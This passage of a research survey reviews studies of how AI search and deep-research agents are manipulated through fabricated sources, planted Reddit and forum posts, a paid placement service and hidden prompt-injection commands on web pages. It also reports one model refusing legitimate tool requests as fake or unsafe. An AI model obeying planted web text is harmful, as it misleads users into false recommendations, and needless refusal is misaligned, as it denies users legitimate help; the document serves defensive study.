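Every added source also had a new name and new wording, and often came from a different type of site. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, changed some of these features separately. They showed four models short news reports about invented people, attributed to invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

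| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that all reprint one story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

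Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlets, phi4 to both outlets and repetition, and Gemini 2.5 Pro to new wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted a single report, so its acceptance could not rise much further. Such differences between models may also explain why repetition had no clear effect on Gemini-3-Flash but swayed all 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested.

The claims were about people who did not exist, so none of the four models could tell which were true, and they accepted true claims almost as often as false ones. "Unsure" would have been a reasonable answer. When Metales and colleagues allowed it, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 11% of the false claims after one report, but 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports.

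The note about reprints stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from accepting any of the copied claims. When the reports were worded differently but carried a similar note, the model still accepted 36% of the claims. Agents on the web seldom get such a note, and a manipulator can easily reword a text.

Adding sources doesn't always help the attacker. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) planted misleading material among the documents research agents read. One planted document led to the false conclusion in 54.7% of cases, three in 61.0% and five in 58.3%. If a single document is already persuasive, others may add little. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) kept the number of reports the same and varied how many publishers they came from. Qwen3-4B, a small model, wrongly treated a claim as verified in 78.3% of cases with several publishers and 75.0% with one. There is no clear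 difference between these rates, but both are so high that a modest effect would be hard to see.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports that agents in simulated networks accepted false claims about 99% of the time when all ten search results were fabricated.

Links between fake pages can also influence what an agent reads next. In *EcoGEO*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) placed one fake buying guide fifth in a list of ten results. The guide linked to an official website, reviews, expert articles, news reports, forum threads and social media posts about the same invented product. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen-3.6-27B recommended the product more often with this network than with a single optimised page. If an agent searched for the product by name, the simulated search returned pages from the same network. Trying to verify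 the product therefore led the agent to more of the manipulator's claims. This could not happen in SearchGEO, where follow-up searches were clean.

### Answers that shifted without a recommendation

On Chen and colleagues' output shift scale, a score of 0.25 means roughly that the answer mentions the invented product neutrally, and 0.5 that it presents the product as a serious option alongside the standard advice. They compared each answer's score with the score of the same model's answer to the same question with clean results, and counted increases of at least 0.3.

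Among answers that did not recommend the product, such a shift followed 15.0% of citation chains, 9.6% of forged authority attacks and 8.8% of false agreement attacks. For hidden text and misleading snippets, the rate was 2.5–2.7%. Those attacks barely worked, so much of that rate may be ordinary variation between answers, and the other figures probably include some of it too. Attacks on Claude-Sonnet-4.6 never succeeded, but 8 of the 264 were followed by shifted answers, so the fakes may sometimes have affected it.

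The stealth scores are more encouraging. Answers that recommended an invented product averaged 0.39 for credibility, compared with 0.79 for the others, so a sceptical reader might notice that something is wrong.

A model is less likely than an outside judge to detect that its own answer was misled. In the consumer technology cases, Chen and colleagues had each model grade its own answers by the same criteria as the outside judge. The models gave their misled answers 0.61 on average, while the judge gave them 0.30. When the models had resisted the attack, the two grades were almost equal (0.80 and 0.75), so general leniency can't explain most of the gap. A model that accepted the fake evidence while writing probably still accepts it while grading, so asking an agent to review its own work is a poor way to find this kind of error.

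### A warning and a different framework

Chen and colleagues tried two changes on three of the more vulnerable models. In the first, they warned the agent in its instructions to rank sources by quality, find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and treat web text as possibly hostile. In the second, they ran the model inside OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework, with its default settings.

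| Model | Attack success without changes | With the warning | Inside OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The warning to require two or three independent sources reduced the success of false agreement by 18 to 23 percentage points in all three models, even though an attacker can supply three sources. It did not help against citation chains on Gemini-3-Flash, where the success rate went from 65.9% to 68.2%.

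OpenClaw raised the success rate of forged-authority attacks against Gemini-3-Flash from 27.3% to 59.1%, but lowered it against the other two models. Chen and colleagues did not find out which part of OpenClaw was responsible. They also had to tell the agents in OpenClaw to search. Without that instruction, Gemini-3-Flash searched in 29% of cases and MiniMax-M2.7 in 0.3%, so in ordinary use these agents might often answer without reading any website.

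### Accepting invented add-ons and refusing real ones

For most questions, a user still has to act on a bad recommendation. Chen and colleagues also asked agents to recommend skills (add-on packages), and those recommendations include the install command, which makes them nearly actions.

A separate test used ten high-stakes requests about OpenClaw, each run both with clean search results and with three fake sources that agreed with each other. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini had been the two most resistant models in the main test, but here they failed in opposite ways. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten clean requests sensibly, then recommended the fabricated skill in all ten attacks. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 refused every attack but gave no useful answer to any of the clean requests. In eight of the clean requests, it rejected OpenClaw itself, or a genuine way of adding skills to it, as fake or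 unsafe.

GPT-5.4-mini made the same mistake with agent systems other than OpenClaw. On six requests for each of three agent systems, it accepted 17 of 18 fabricated skills, and the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16. Hidden text had never worked on GPT-5.4-mini in the main test, but it succeeded in all four OpenClaw cases where the researchers tried it. One possible explanation for both results is that a model relying on its training can ignore a fake antivirus program because it knows the real ones, but may know too little about a new kind of add-on to notice that one is invented.

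Claude-Sonnet-4.6's mistake seems narrower, though all the samples are tiny. The model rejected none of the legitimate tools in 11 clean requests about ordinary developer software and Hermes Agent, another agent framework. When the researchers lowered the stakes in four of the OpenClaw requests by having the skill only read information and not act on it, the model stopped calling the legitimate tools fake, but it still gave no useful answer in three of the four.

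### Other tests rank the models differently

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) tested some of the same models and got nearly the reverse order. They gave 12 models ten saved search results for each of 225 products. In the top three results, they replaced the name of a real brand with an invented one and changed nothing else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the invented brand in 49.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 13.3%.

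The type of fake may explain part of the reversal. SearchGEO used pages that were false from the start, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was good at recognising them as coordinated. Luo and Chen changed one name in genuine pages at genuine addresses, which left much less to recognise. Fully invented reviews misled 11 of the 12 models more often than the altered pages did, the exception being Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models in Luo and Chen's test also couldn't search again. Most of the material was in Chinese, although an English version gave similar rates for eight of the models. None of this explains why Gemini 3 Flash did so well.

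The position of a fake page mattered much more here than in SearchGEO. Among six open-weight models, a single altered page misled the two most vulnerable in 27% of cases when it ranked first, but in only 1–4% when it ranked lower. SearchGEO compared positions using three fake results each time, so position may matter mainly when a fake page has no others to support it. As in SearchGEO, attacks succeeded more often when there were more fake pages.

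Warning the models to be careful with unfamiliar brands and to look for agreement between sources had the opposite effect. It raised the rate by an average of 24 points for the six closed models, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Luo and Chen suggest that the warning draws a model's attention to a fake name it would otherwise have passed over. But SearchGEO also used a warning to look for agreement between sources, and it helped all three models. So developers can't assume a warning is harmless.

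In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They mixed 770 fake pages into 72,039 real ones and let ten agents search and open pages freely. They kept the invented brands, the false claims and the number of fake pages the same, but made the presentation more convincing, first using bare assertions, then guides and reviews, and finally ratings, certificates, reports and customer feedback. The table gives the share of answers that presented the brand favourably, counting only cases in which the agent saw a fake page that named the brand.

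| Agent | Bare claim | In a guide or review | With forged evidence | With forged evidence, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Average of all ten | 43.4% | 48.0% | 51.0% | 38.8% |

Judging by the percentages, each cell covers only about 60 cases, so small differences between cells mean little. The rates also can't be compared with SearchGEO's, because the questions, fakes and counting methods differ. Even so, nothing in the rates suggests that newer models have solved the problem.

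Agents rarely checked what they read. They looked up the suspicious brand and then read a new, genuine page in about 2% of cases, or 17% after the warning. Judging by the reported figures, warned agents that had accepted a brand and then checked it dropped it in 17 of 23 cases, although Bi and colleagues emphasise that checking rarely led an agent to correct itself. The bigger problem seems to be how rarely agents check. The warning also had drawbacks, since agents used about a quarter more text on average and all ten gave less useful answers.

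The two studies also found opposite effects from reasoning, the text that some models write for themselves before they answer. Reasoning reduced the attack success rate from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi K3 in Bi and colleagues' test, but raised it by 18 points for a small Qwen model in Luo and Chen's. This may be because Kimi K3 could search again to check a doubt, while the Qwen model could only reason longer about the same ten pages.

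None of these experiments measures how often fake pages would appear in real search results, but one public demonstration shows that they can. Bi and colleagues describe a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 that invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published false expert reviews, rankings and testimonials about it on the live web. When people asked chatbots to recommend a health bracelet, several listed the Apollo-9 among their top choices.

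## Planting content on sites that agents already trust

Agents may never find a manipulator's own website, as happened with the new sites that Guerra and colleagues left for search engines to discover. A manipulator can avoid this problem by posting on a site that agents already find and cite.

Attackers need a site that agents use often and that strangers can post on. A government health site is unsuitable because only its staff can publish there, and a new blog is unsuitable because agents don't use it often. Forums, video sites and wikis can meet both conditions because they carry *user-generated content*, meaning pages that ordinary account holders can write to. Site reputation abuse in web search also exploits a host site's reputation, but it requires a publisher who agrees to host the pages, while posting on a forum may require only an email address.

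The maker of a fake password manager could therefore add a comment to a popular thread about password managers instead of building a review site. The comment shares the thread's address and search ranking, and it appears among honest comments. An agent seldom knows anything about the commenter, so it relies on the forum's moderators to have removed anything dishonest. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Cornell researcher Hal Triedman says that language models "export their trust" to the moderation systems of sites like Reddit and Wikipedia.

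### The same pages for many questions

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) reports the most detailed test of this method. A deep-research agent breaks a question into many searches and combines the results into a long report with citations. Zhang and colleagues found that many different searches led to the same few pages. This overlap can weaken the protection that an agent should get from running searches an outsider can't predict and seeing a wide range of sources.

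They put 176 questions to three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions fell into 11 groups, each on one topic, such as antivirus software, brunch in Detroit or cancelling a cable subscription. All three systems searched through Google and wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Eight sites with user-generated content supplied 16.7% of the addresses that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. For each system, more than half of these addresses were on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of themed forums called subreddits.

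To find the pages that a manipulator would want to alter, the researchers measured each page's *recurrence*:

ρ(*u*) = (1/*n*) · Σ 1[*u* ∈ *R*(*q*)]

The sum covers the *n* questions in a group, and *R*(*q*) is the set of pages that the agent retrieves for question *q*. Each term is 1 if page *u* is in that set and 0 if it isn't, so ρ is the share of questions for which the agent retrieves the page. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, which gives the video a recurrence of 1. A page retrieved for three of those questions would have a recurrence of 0.27.

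Each system retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions in at least 10 of the 11 question groups. The number of these repeated pages varied greatly by topic. STORM retrieved 48 about cancelling Comcast's Xfinity service but only one about weight-loss supplements.

Some of this repetition is unsurprising, because most questions in each group are rewordings of one to three originals. But real users also word the same question differently, so the result still matters to a manipulator. The 17–23% range is harder to generalise, because the researchers chose topics on which people often consult forums.

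### Thirteen words in a search result

Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack without posting anything on the live web. For each system and topic, they picked the user-generated page that the system had retrieved most often. A program intercepted the search results before they reached the agent and changed them only if the chosen page was among them. It added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to that page's snippet, which was normally about 25 words long. The agent therefore had to find the page by itself, unlike in SearchGEO, where the fakes always held the top places for a matching search.

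The paper describes its main result in two ways. According to the abstract, 38–51% of the generated reports cited the planted text. According to the introduction, the reports mentioned the invented name in 38–51% of the cases in which the search returned the altered snippet. The detailed results show that the introduction is right. To get the share of all reports that mentioned the name, we have to multiply by the chance that the agent received the snippet at all:

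P(mentioned) = P(retrieved) · P(mentioned, given retrieval)

Co-STORM received the altered snippet in 60.6% of its runs and mentioned the invented name in 50.6% of those. No report mentioned the name unless the agent had received the planted text, so the name appeared in 30.7% of all its reports (0.606 × 0.506).

| System | Received the planted text | Mentioned the name, if received | Mentioned the name, all reports | All reports, with three pages altered |
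|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 32.8% |

Altering one page therefore gave a user a 22–37% chance of seeing the invented name. That is still high for 13 words of text, and altering three pages raised the chance further.

Success also depended on the subject. When STORM received the planted text, it always mentioned an invented roadside-assistance company but never mentioned an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that an unfamiliar roadside-assistance company blends into the discussion, while an unfamiliar cryptocurrency raises doubt. These figures come from few reports, though, and the results for single topics are unstable. On the questions about cancelling Xfinity, Co-STORM's mention rate after retrieving the planted text was 41% in the main test and 72% in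 another test with planted text of about the same length.

The three systems normally see only snippets from Reddit, because Reddit blocks the simple requests they use to open pages. A commercial agent may be able to read the whole thread, which would give the planted text more competition. To imitate this, the researchers took full threads from an archive and added about 130 words at the end, on three pages per topic. The planted text made up only 0.5–3.9% of what the agents read, but they mentioned the invented name in 30–53% of the cases in which they received it. (The abstract attributes these figures to an attack on an entire subreddit.)

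The paper calls the loss from dilution modest, but only in comparison with the test that altered a single snippet. Compared with the test that altered three snippets, the mention rate after retrieval was 9 to 12 percentage points lower in each of the three systems. This comparison is also imperfect, because the planted text was ten times longer in the full threads.

The researchers counted every report that contained the invented name, even if the name appeared only in a remark that some users had tried the product, so their rates can't be compared directly with SearchGEO's attack success rates.

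Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media that language models treat a random Reddit comment and an article on a government website almost the same. Schuster and colleagues found that 13 models generally trusted government agencies more than social media users, but those models had to choose between two sources that disagreed. A comment that recommends one more restaurant doesn't contradict other sources, so an agent can add the restaurant to its list without deciding which source it trusts more.

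### Moderators and the supplement trade

Some forums already face this kind of manipulation. The subreddit r/biohackers, which covers supplements and experimental drugs, has roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. In late May 2026, its moderators banned new standalone posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, short chains of amino acids that companies sell as experimental treatments. Members can now discuss these subjects only in weekly threads, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026). 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that the moderators blamed companies that were using the forum to influence AI answers, as well as a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written posts.

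Zhang and colleagues say that a supplement forum changed its rules after their work first received publicity. If they mean r/biohackers, the order seems wrong, because 404 Media covered the ban a week before it covered their study, and the spam alone is enough to explain the change.

One of the moderators gave 404 Media an example of the posts they have to detect. Someone who appeared to be an ordinary member asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from a health app. After other accounts replied, the poster edited the post to add a link to the app, supposedly because people kept asking for it. The moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments.

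A short planted comment is even harder to recognise, because it can look just like a sincere recommendation, and moderators can't forbid people to name a restaurant they like. Reddit told 404 Media that it has been removing manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious accounts that appear automated to prove that a human runs them. Volunteer moderators can also miss false content for a long time. Zhang and colleagues recall an editor of Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went undiscovered for over a decade.

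After hearing about the moderators' problem, the researchers ran another simulation. They collected Reddit posts asking whether to take compounds with little formal evidence behind them, such as experimental peptides, and rewrote the posts as 460 questions for Co-STORM. The planted text promoted a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM received this text for 99 questions (21.5%) and named the fake compound in its reports on 46 of them (10% of all 460).

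Because the questions came from Reddit, the searches may have returned Reddit pages more often than an ordinary user's would. But the topic may also matter. In the main test, planted text almost never reached the agents on common questions about building muscle or losing weight, perhaps because health authorities and other established sites answer them. An obscure peptide is closer to a data void, and people who ask about one may have only forums to go on.

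### Three defences

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they examined stops the attack without making the reports worse. However, their own figures show only a small loss of quality from the simplest defence, which was to block all eight user-generated sites and so keep out any text planted there. Co-STORM used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its average quality score, which another language model awarded on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.30 to 4.26.

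The score may understate the loss, because the researchers say it mainly reflects how well the model writes. A forum is sometimes the only place to learn how a company treats customers who try to cancel. Blocking also does nothing about other sites that strangers can write to. Even so, it seems worthwhile for medical questions, for which OpenAI's sample filter already blocks three of the eight sites.

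The researchers next looked for signs of planted text in the search results. A common filter removes text with high *perplexity*, meaning its words are hard for a language model to predict. This works against attacks that use garbled text to fool a search system. But the planted snippets were more fluent than real users' comments, so the filter would remove the real comments first. Removing the most fluent text instead would not help much. Given one planted and one real snippet, the best of three such detectors would pick out the planted one 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

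An agent could also ask a language model to inspect each search result for manipulation. Checking only the user-generated pages would increase the number of model calls by 7–11%, which seems practical. The researchers estimated this increase but not how many planted texts the check would catch, so their results don't rule out this defense.

The last defence compared finished reports. Reports containing planted text scored 0.86–0.89 for similarity to clean reports on the same question, where 1 is a perfect match. Clean reports on different questions from the same group scored only 0.72–0.80 when compared with each other. Zhang and colleagues infer that a manipulated report is at least as plausible as a clean one. But two answers to the same question will naturally resemble each other more than answers to different questions, so two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer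 baseline. Even if the check worked, it would be difficult to use because an agent has no report that it knows to be clean.

### What the simulation leaves open

The researchers could not attack OpenAI's or Google's deep-research products by altering search results, because the searches run on the companies' own servers. They considered it unethical to publish false content on the live web instead, so they only examined which pages the two products cited when answering the same 176 questions. Gemini Deep Research took 623 of its 5,157 citations (12.1%) from user-generated sites and cited one video about cancelling Xfinity 19 times. OpenAI Deep Research took 3 of its 748 citations from such sites.

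A report can use a page without citing it, and the researchers couldn't see what either product had retrieved, so the results don't establish that OpenAI's product is much safer. The researchers also mention earlier work by Mochizuki and colleagues, who found that outsiders could easily modify 7–30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. This shows that commercial systems are exposed to planted text, but not how often they would repeat it.

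The simulation also leaves out some of the manipulator's work. On a real forum, a planted comment has to survive moderation and then reach the search index. The researchers measured neither step, and their simulated comments could not be deleted.

### Sites that are often cited and easy to post on

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), based at Fudan University in Shanghai, published content on the live web for *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They studied ten consumer AI search systems, of which four (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Google AI) mainly serve the English-language web and six (including Doubao and DeepSeek) the Chinese-language web.

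In March 2026, the researchers asked every system the same 120 questions about products, technical details, news and opinions, and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites. Grok supplied over a third of the citations, averaging 52 per question compared with 6.5 for Qwen.

A small number of sites received a large share of the citations. The 20 most-cited sites accounted for 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of those from Wenxin, the Chinese company Baidu's system, with the other eight systems in between. But on average, two systems shared only about 7 of their top 20 sites. Some systems strongly favoured sites owned by their parent companies. Doubao took 25.9% of its citations from sites owned by its parent, ByteDance, 13.5 times the share those sites received from the other systems. A manipulator therefore can't assume that planting content on a site popular with one system will also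 influence another.

Liu and colleagues then examined who could publish on these sites. Ordinary users could post on six to ten of each system's ten most-cited sites. Many of these sites also carry professional work, so ordinary users may not have written the cited pages. To test how easy posting was, the researchers tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing platforms and to publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. Fifteen of the platforms had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting. On 18, any review of a new post took only minutes.

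The paper calls this mismatch a *citation–governance gap*. The company that runs the AI system chooses which sites to cite, while another company usually decides who may write on them. A platform may accept a post that breaks none of its rules without considering that an AI system might later present the post as evidence. Checking either company's rules alone would miss the problem.

Planting content on Reddit is harder than the Cornell study suggests. Google AI and Grok cited Reddit more than any other site, but the Fudan researchers found it hard for newcomers to use. Many of its forums, called subreddits, require karma, the points an account earns when other users approve of its posts, and moderators readily delete posts. The Cornell researchers assumed in their simulation that anyone could add a comment to a subreddit and that the comment would stay there.

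### Invented topics on the live web

In April, Liu and colleagues tested whether posts on frequently cited platforms would appear in AI answers. For each AI system, they chose the site it cited most among those where they could publish. Some systems had the same top site, so this gave nine platforms. They posted three articles on each platform, one about an invented engineering concept, one arguing about whether AI would replace junior programmers, and one about an invented keyboard. The articles included made-up names and figures so that the researchers could recognise their content in an answer. They then asked every system five questions about each topic every day for a week.

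| Topic | Systems that cited a post | Answers that cited a post | Answers with a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented engineering concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| AI and junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

The percentages in the table leave out systems that never cited a post on the topic, and count the others only from the day they first cited one. They measure how persistent the citations were but overstate how often a user would have seen one. Over the full week, 176 of 1,004 answers (17.5%) cited a post and 75 (7.5%) repeated a planted detail.

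All four English-language systems cited posts about the invented concept, as did four of the six Chinese ones. Only the researchers' posts mentioned the concept, a situation known as a data void. On the question about programmers, which people had already discussed at length, Perplexity was the only English-language system to cite a post. None of the four cited the posts about the keyboard. Competition from existing pages is the most natural explanation for the gap, but the experiment can't show this because the topics also differed in other ways.

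Citations also didn't reliably indicate influence. After Perplexity first cited the invented concept, 13 of its 35 answers linked to a post, but none repeated a planted detail. Grok linked to a post in 30 of 32 answers and repeated a detail in 17. The researchers didn't measure whether the answers endorsed the claims, so even a repeated detail doesn't prove that the system treated it as true.

A follow-up tested ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a television show and a bookstore, with one post on each of three platforms. Nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one system's answers. The exception was a storage box whose name the systems apparently mistook for something else. On average, about half of the systems cited a post on a given topic. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a planted detail, a much smaller gap between the two rates than in the first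 experiment.

The follow-up doesn't show a clear difference between Chinese and English-language systems. Doubao, Yuanbao and Perplexity cited the most topics, and DeepSeek cited none. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, the paper gives no separate results for ChatGPT, Grok or Google AI in this test.

### The platform mattered more than the number of posts

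To compare platforms, Liu and colleagues wrote a pair of similar articles about each of five little-known travel destinations. They posted one article from each pair on a platform that AI systems often cited and the other on a platform that they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited platform appeared in answers first. The researchers then added more posts to the less-cited platforms. The most successful of these platforms needed 20 posts before any system cited one. The least successful, a blog that the researchers hosted themselves, had 40 posts and no citations after a week.

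The blog may have failed because search engines hadn't found it after only a week, rather than because AI systems distrusted it. That delay would still be a problem for a manipulator who wants quick results, but we can't tell from the result how the blog would have done after several months.

Publishing more posts on an often-cited platform may still increase citations. The researchers published between 1 and 20 articles about each invented product on Sohu, a Chinese web portal. Citations rose from 24 for the product with one article to 128 for the product with 20, though part of this increase could come from differences between the products. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the articles.

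Even if a moderator quickly deletes a planted post, some AI answers may continue to cite it. The researchers deleted the 27 articles from their first experiment after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the deleted posts about the engineering concept when monitoring ended four days later.

Because the researchers tested live systems, they saw only the final answers and citations. When a system ignored a post, they couldn't tell whether its search had missed the post or its model had rejected it. They avoided health, finance and politics for ethical reasons and promoted no real brands, so the results don't show how easily a real company could displace its competitors in a crowded market. Search Engine Journal adds that the paper doesn't specify which Google product the researchers tested, and that the experiments predate Google's clarification on 15 May that its spam policies cover attempts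 to manipulate AI answers in its search engine.

### A $14 purchase

Companies already sell this kind of placement. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported on a television investigation in which one provider claimed it could get a client's product into the top three recommendations on almost any AI system. The investigation also found services that spread false information about a client's competitors. Such claims of success are advertising, so Liu and colleagues bought a service to see what would happen.

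A seller was paid $14 to promote an invented medical-imaging technique that no AI system or search engine had any information about. Within 28 minutes, the seller had published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms. Within another hour, the chatbot Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated planted details in its answer.

This single case shows that a cheap purchase can work, but not how often it would work for other sellers, topics or AI systems. The technique was also another data void, so the seller had no competing pages to overcome.

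The purchase reveals a weakness in the test of posting barriers, which measured what a new account could do. Toutiao, one of the five platforms, did not let the researchers post from an account with fewer than 1,000 followers, but the seller placed four of the 13 posts there. The seller used older accounts that had posted about unrelated businesses. Rules that keep newcomers out may therefore do little to stop a seller with established accounts.

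## Text and pages meant only for the machine

Forum moderators can delete planted comments they see, but a manipulator can avoid human readers by putting the message where only software will receive it. For example, the owner of a website for a fake password manager could hide text in the page's code, send AI agents a different page from the one people see, get a user's assistant to remember the site as trustworthy, or write a flattering description of the site in a format meant for machines.

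### Text that a browser does not show

A web page's code can include text that a browser doesn't display, such as programmers' comments and labels for search engines. The server also sends technical notes, called HTTP headers, before the page. A site owner can make ordinary text invisible by giving it the same colour as the background, as early web spammers did.

Whether an agent receives hidden text depends on how it reads the page. According to Google's guide for website owners, agents that control a browser may look at a screenshot, inspect the page's underlying structure, or use the accessibility tree, a description of the page that screen readers also use. White text on a white background would not show in a screenshot but would be in the underlying structure. Other tools give the model only the page's words, without the code, so it can't tell which words were invisible.

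Hidden text can contain a command to the model, such as to treat the site as the only reliable source. Security researchers use the term *prompt injection* for placing instructions in content that a model reads so that the model obeys them. Hidden text can also contain a false claim, such as that the password manager has passed a security audit. Either might make the agent trust the site more.

The effect normally lasts for one answer, but it can recur whenever an agent reads the page. A developer can look for hidden text by comparing the words in the code with those on the screen. Many legitimate pages also hide text, such as menus that open with a click, so a difference doesn't prove manipulation.

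### Early attacks on commercial assistants

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested hidden commands on two commercial search assistants, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They published 50 web pages about invented cameras, books and news, and asked the assistants for recommendations. Without a hidden command, Bing always recommended both of two similar cameras. When one camera's page contained a hidden command, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as its rival, because it left the rival out of some answers.

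The commands also worked against famous brands. When an invented camera competed with real ones from companies such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Bing recommended the invented camera in 34.0% of cases without an attack and 59.4% with one. The rate for the real cameras was 57.9%.

In these tests, the request told the assistant to search the researchers' own website, so the assistant was bound to find the pages. Nestaas and colleagues therefore tried a more natural question that didn't name a website. They first added a footnote to their laboratory's page on the software site GitHub, claiming that this page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. When asked about the laboratory, both assistants repeated that the GitHub page was the most reliable source, and they often failed to cite the laboratory's main website, even though it was the top search result.

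A page could also promote a different site. Nestaas and colleagues put a command on one page that told Bing to cite only one invented newspaper. This worked in up to 25% of cases, and most often when the page came last in the search results. In 80% of the successful attacks, Bing did not mention the page that contained the command, so a user could not have traced the advice to it.

When four products competed, each seller gained by adding a hidden command, whatever the others did. But when all four added one, the assistants recommended each product less often than when none did. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which everyone ends up worse off when each party makes its own best choice. An honest company could therefore feel pressure to copy a dishonest rival.

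Newer models seem much more resistant. Hidden commands succeeded in only 0.3% of cases in SearchGEO, though the two tests differ too much for an exact comparison. This resistance may not last as attackers adapt. Gavish (2026) writes for Google's AI security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that developers can't solve this problem once and move on.

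### How common hidden commands are

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched for prompt injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used a program to look for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials on the subject. Google's security team had the same problem when it scanned Common Crawl.

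The search found 12,075 genuine prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million. They came from 285 hosts (a host is roughly one website). Khodayari and colleagues found about 3,300 more through two services that scan internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387 on 2,042 hosts. Most were not meant to make the site look trustworthy.

| Apparent aim | Prompt injections | Hosts |
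|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the agent's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improving a reputation or getting more exposure | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Some prompt injections had more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total. Reputation was an aim of 9.9% of all the prompt injections. These included 1,040 that promoted content or products, 542 that demanded citations and 502 that demanded positive reviews. Nearly all the demands for citations seem to come from one website, which repeated the same text on 540 pages. The number of hosts is therefore a better guide to how many site owners do this. Of the hosts, 6.8% had a prompt injection aimed at reputation.

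All these figures are lower bounds, because the search could find only wording that the researchers had anticipated. The search was also for commands, so it would miss a hidden false claim, such as a sentence about a security audit that never happened. The survey therefore doesn't show how common such claims are.

About 87% of the prompt injections were invisible to human visitors. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained a prompt injection then. Khodayari and colleagues also cite Google's finding that malicious prompt injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that Google's scan found some attempts at search engine optimisation, along with pranks and attempts to keep AI agents away.

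### Cleaning a page can hide the evidence

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the commands by asking 13 models to summarise the pages where the commands appeared. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. The models obeyed the command in 81 runs (1.6%).

Models obeyed hidden instructions in 3.9% of runs when they received a page as plain text, but in 1.1% when they received its code. Khodayari and colleagues think this is because the code shows that the text was hidden, whereas in plain text it looks like any other sentence. Although 20.3% of the runs with code failed, often because the page was too long for the model, excluding them would raise the rate only to about 1.4%, so failures don't explain the gap. A tool that strips a page down to plain text to help the model read it can therefore remove the best sign of manipulation.

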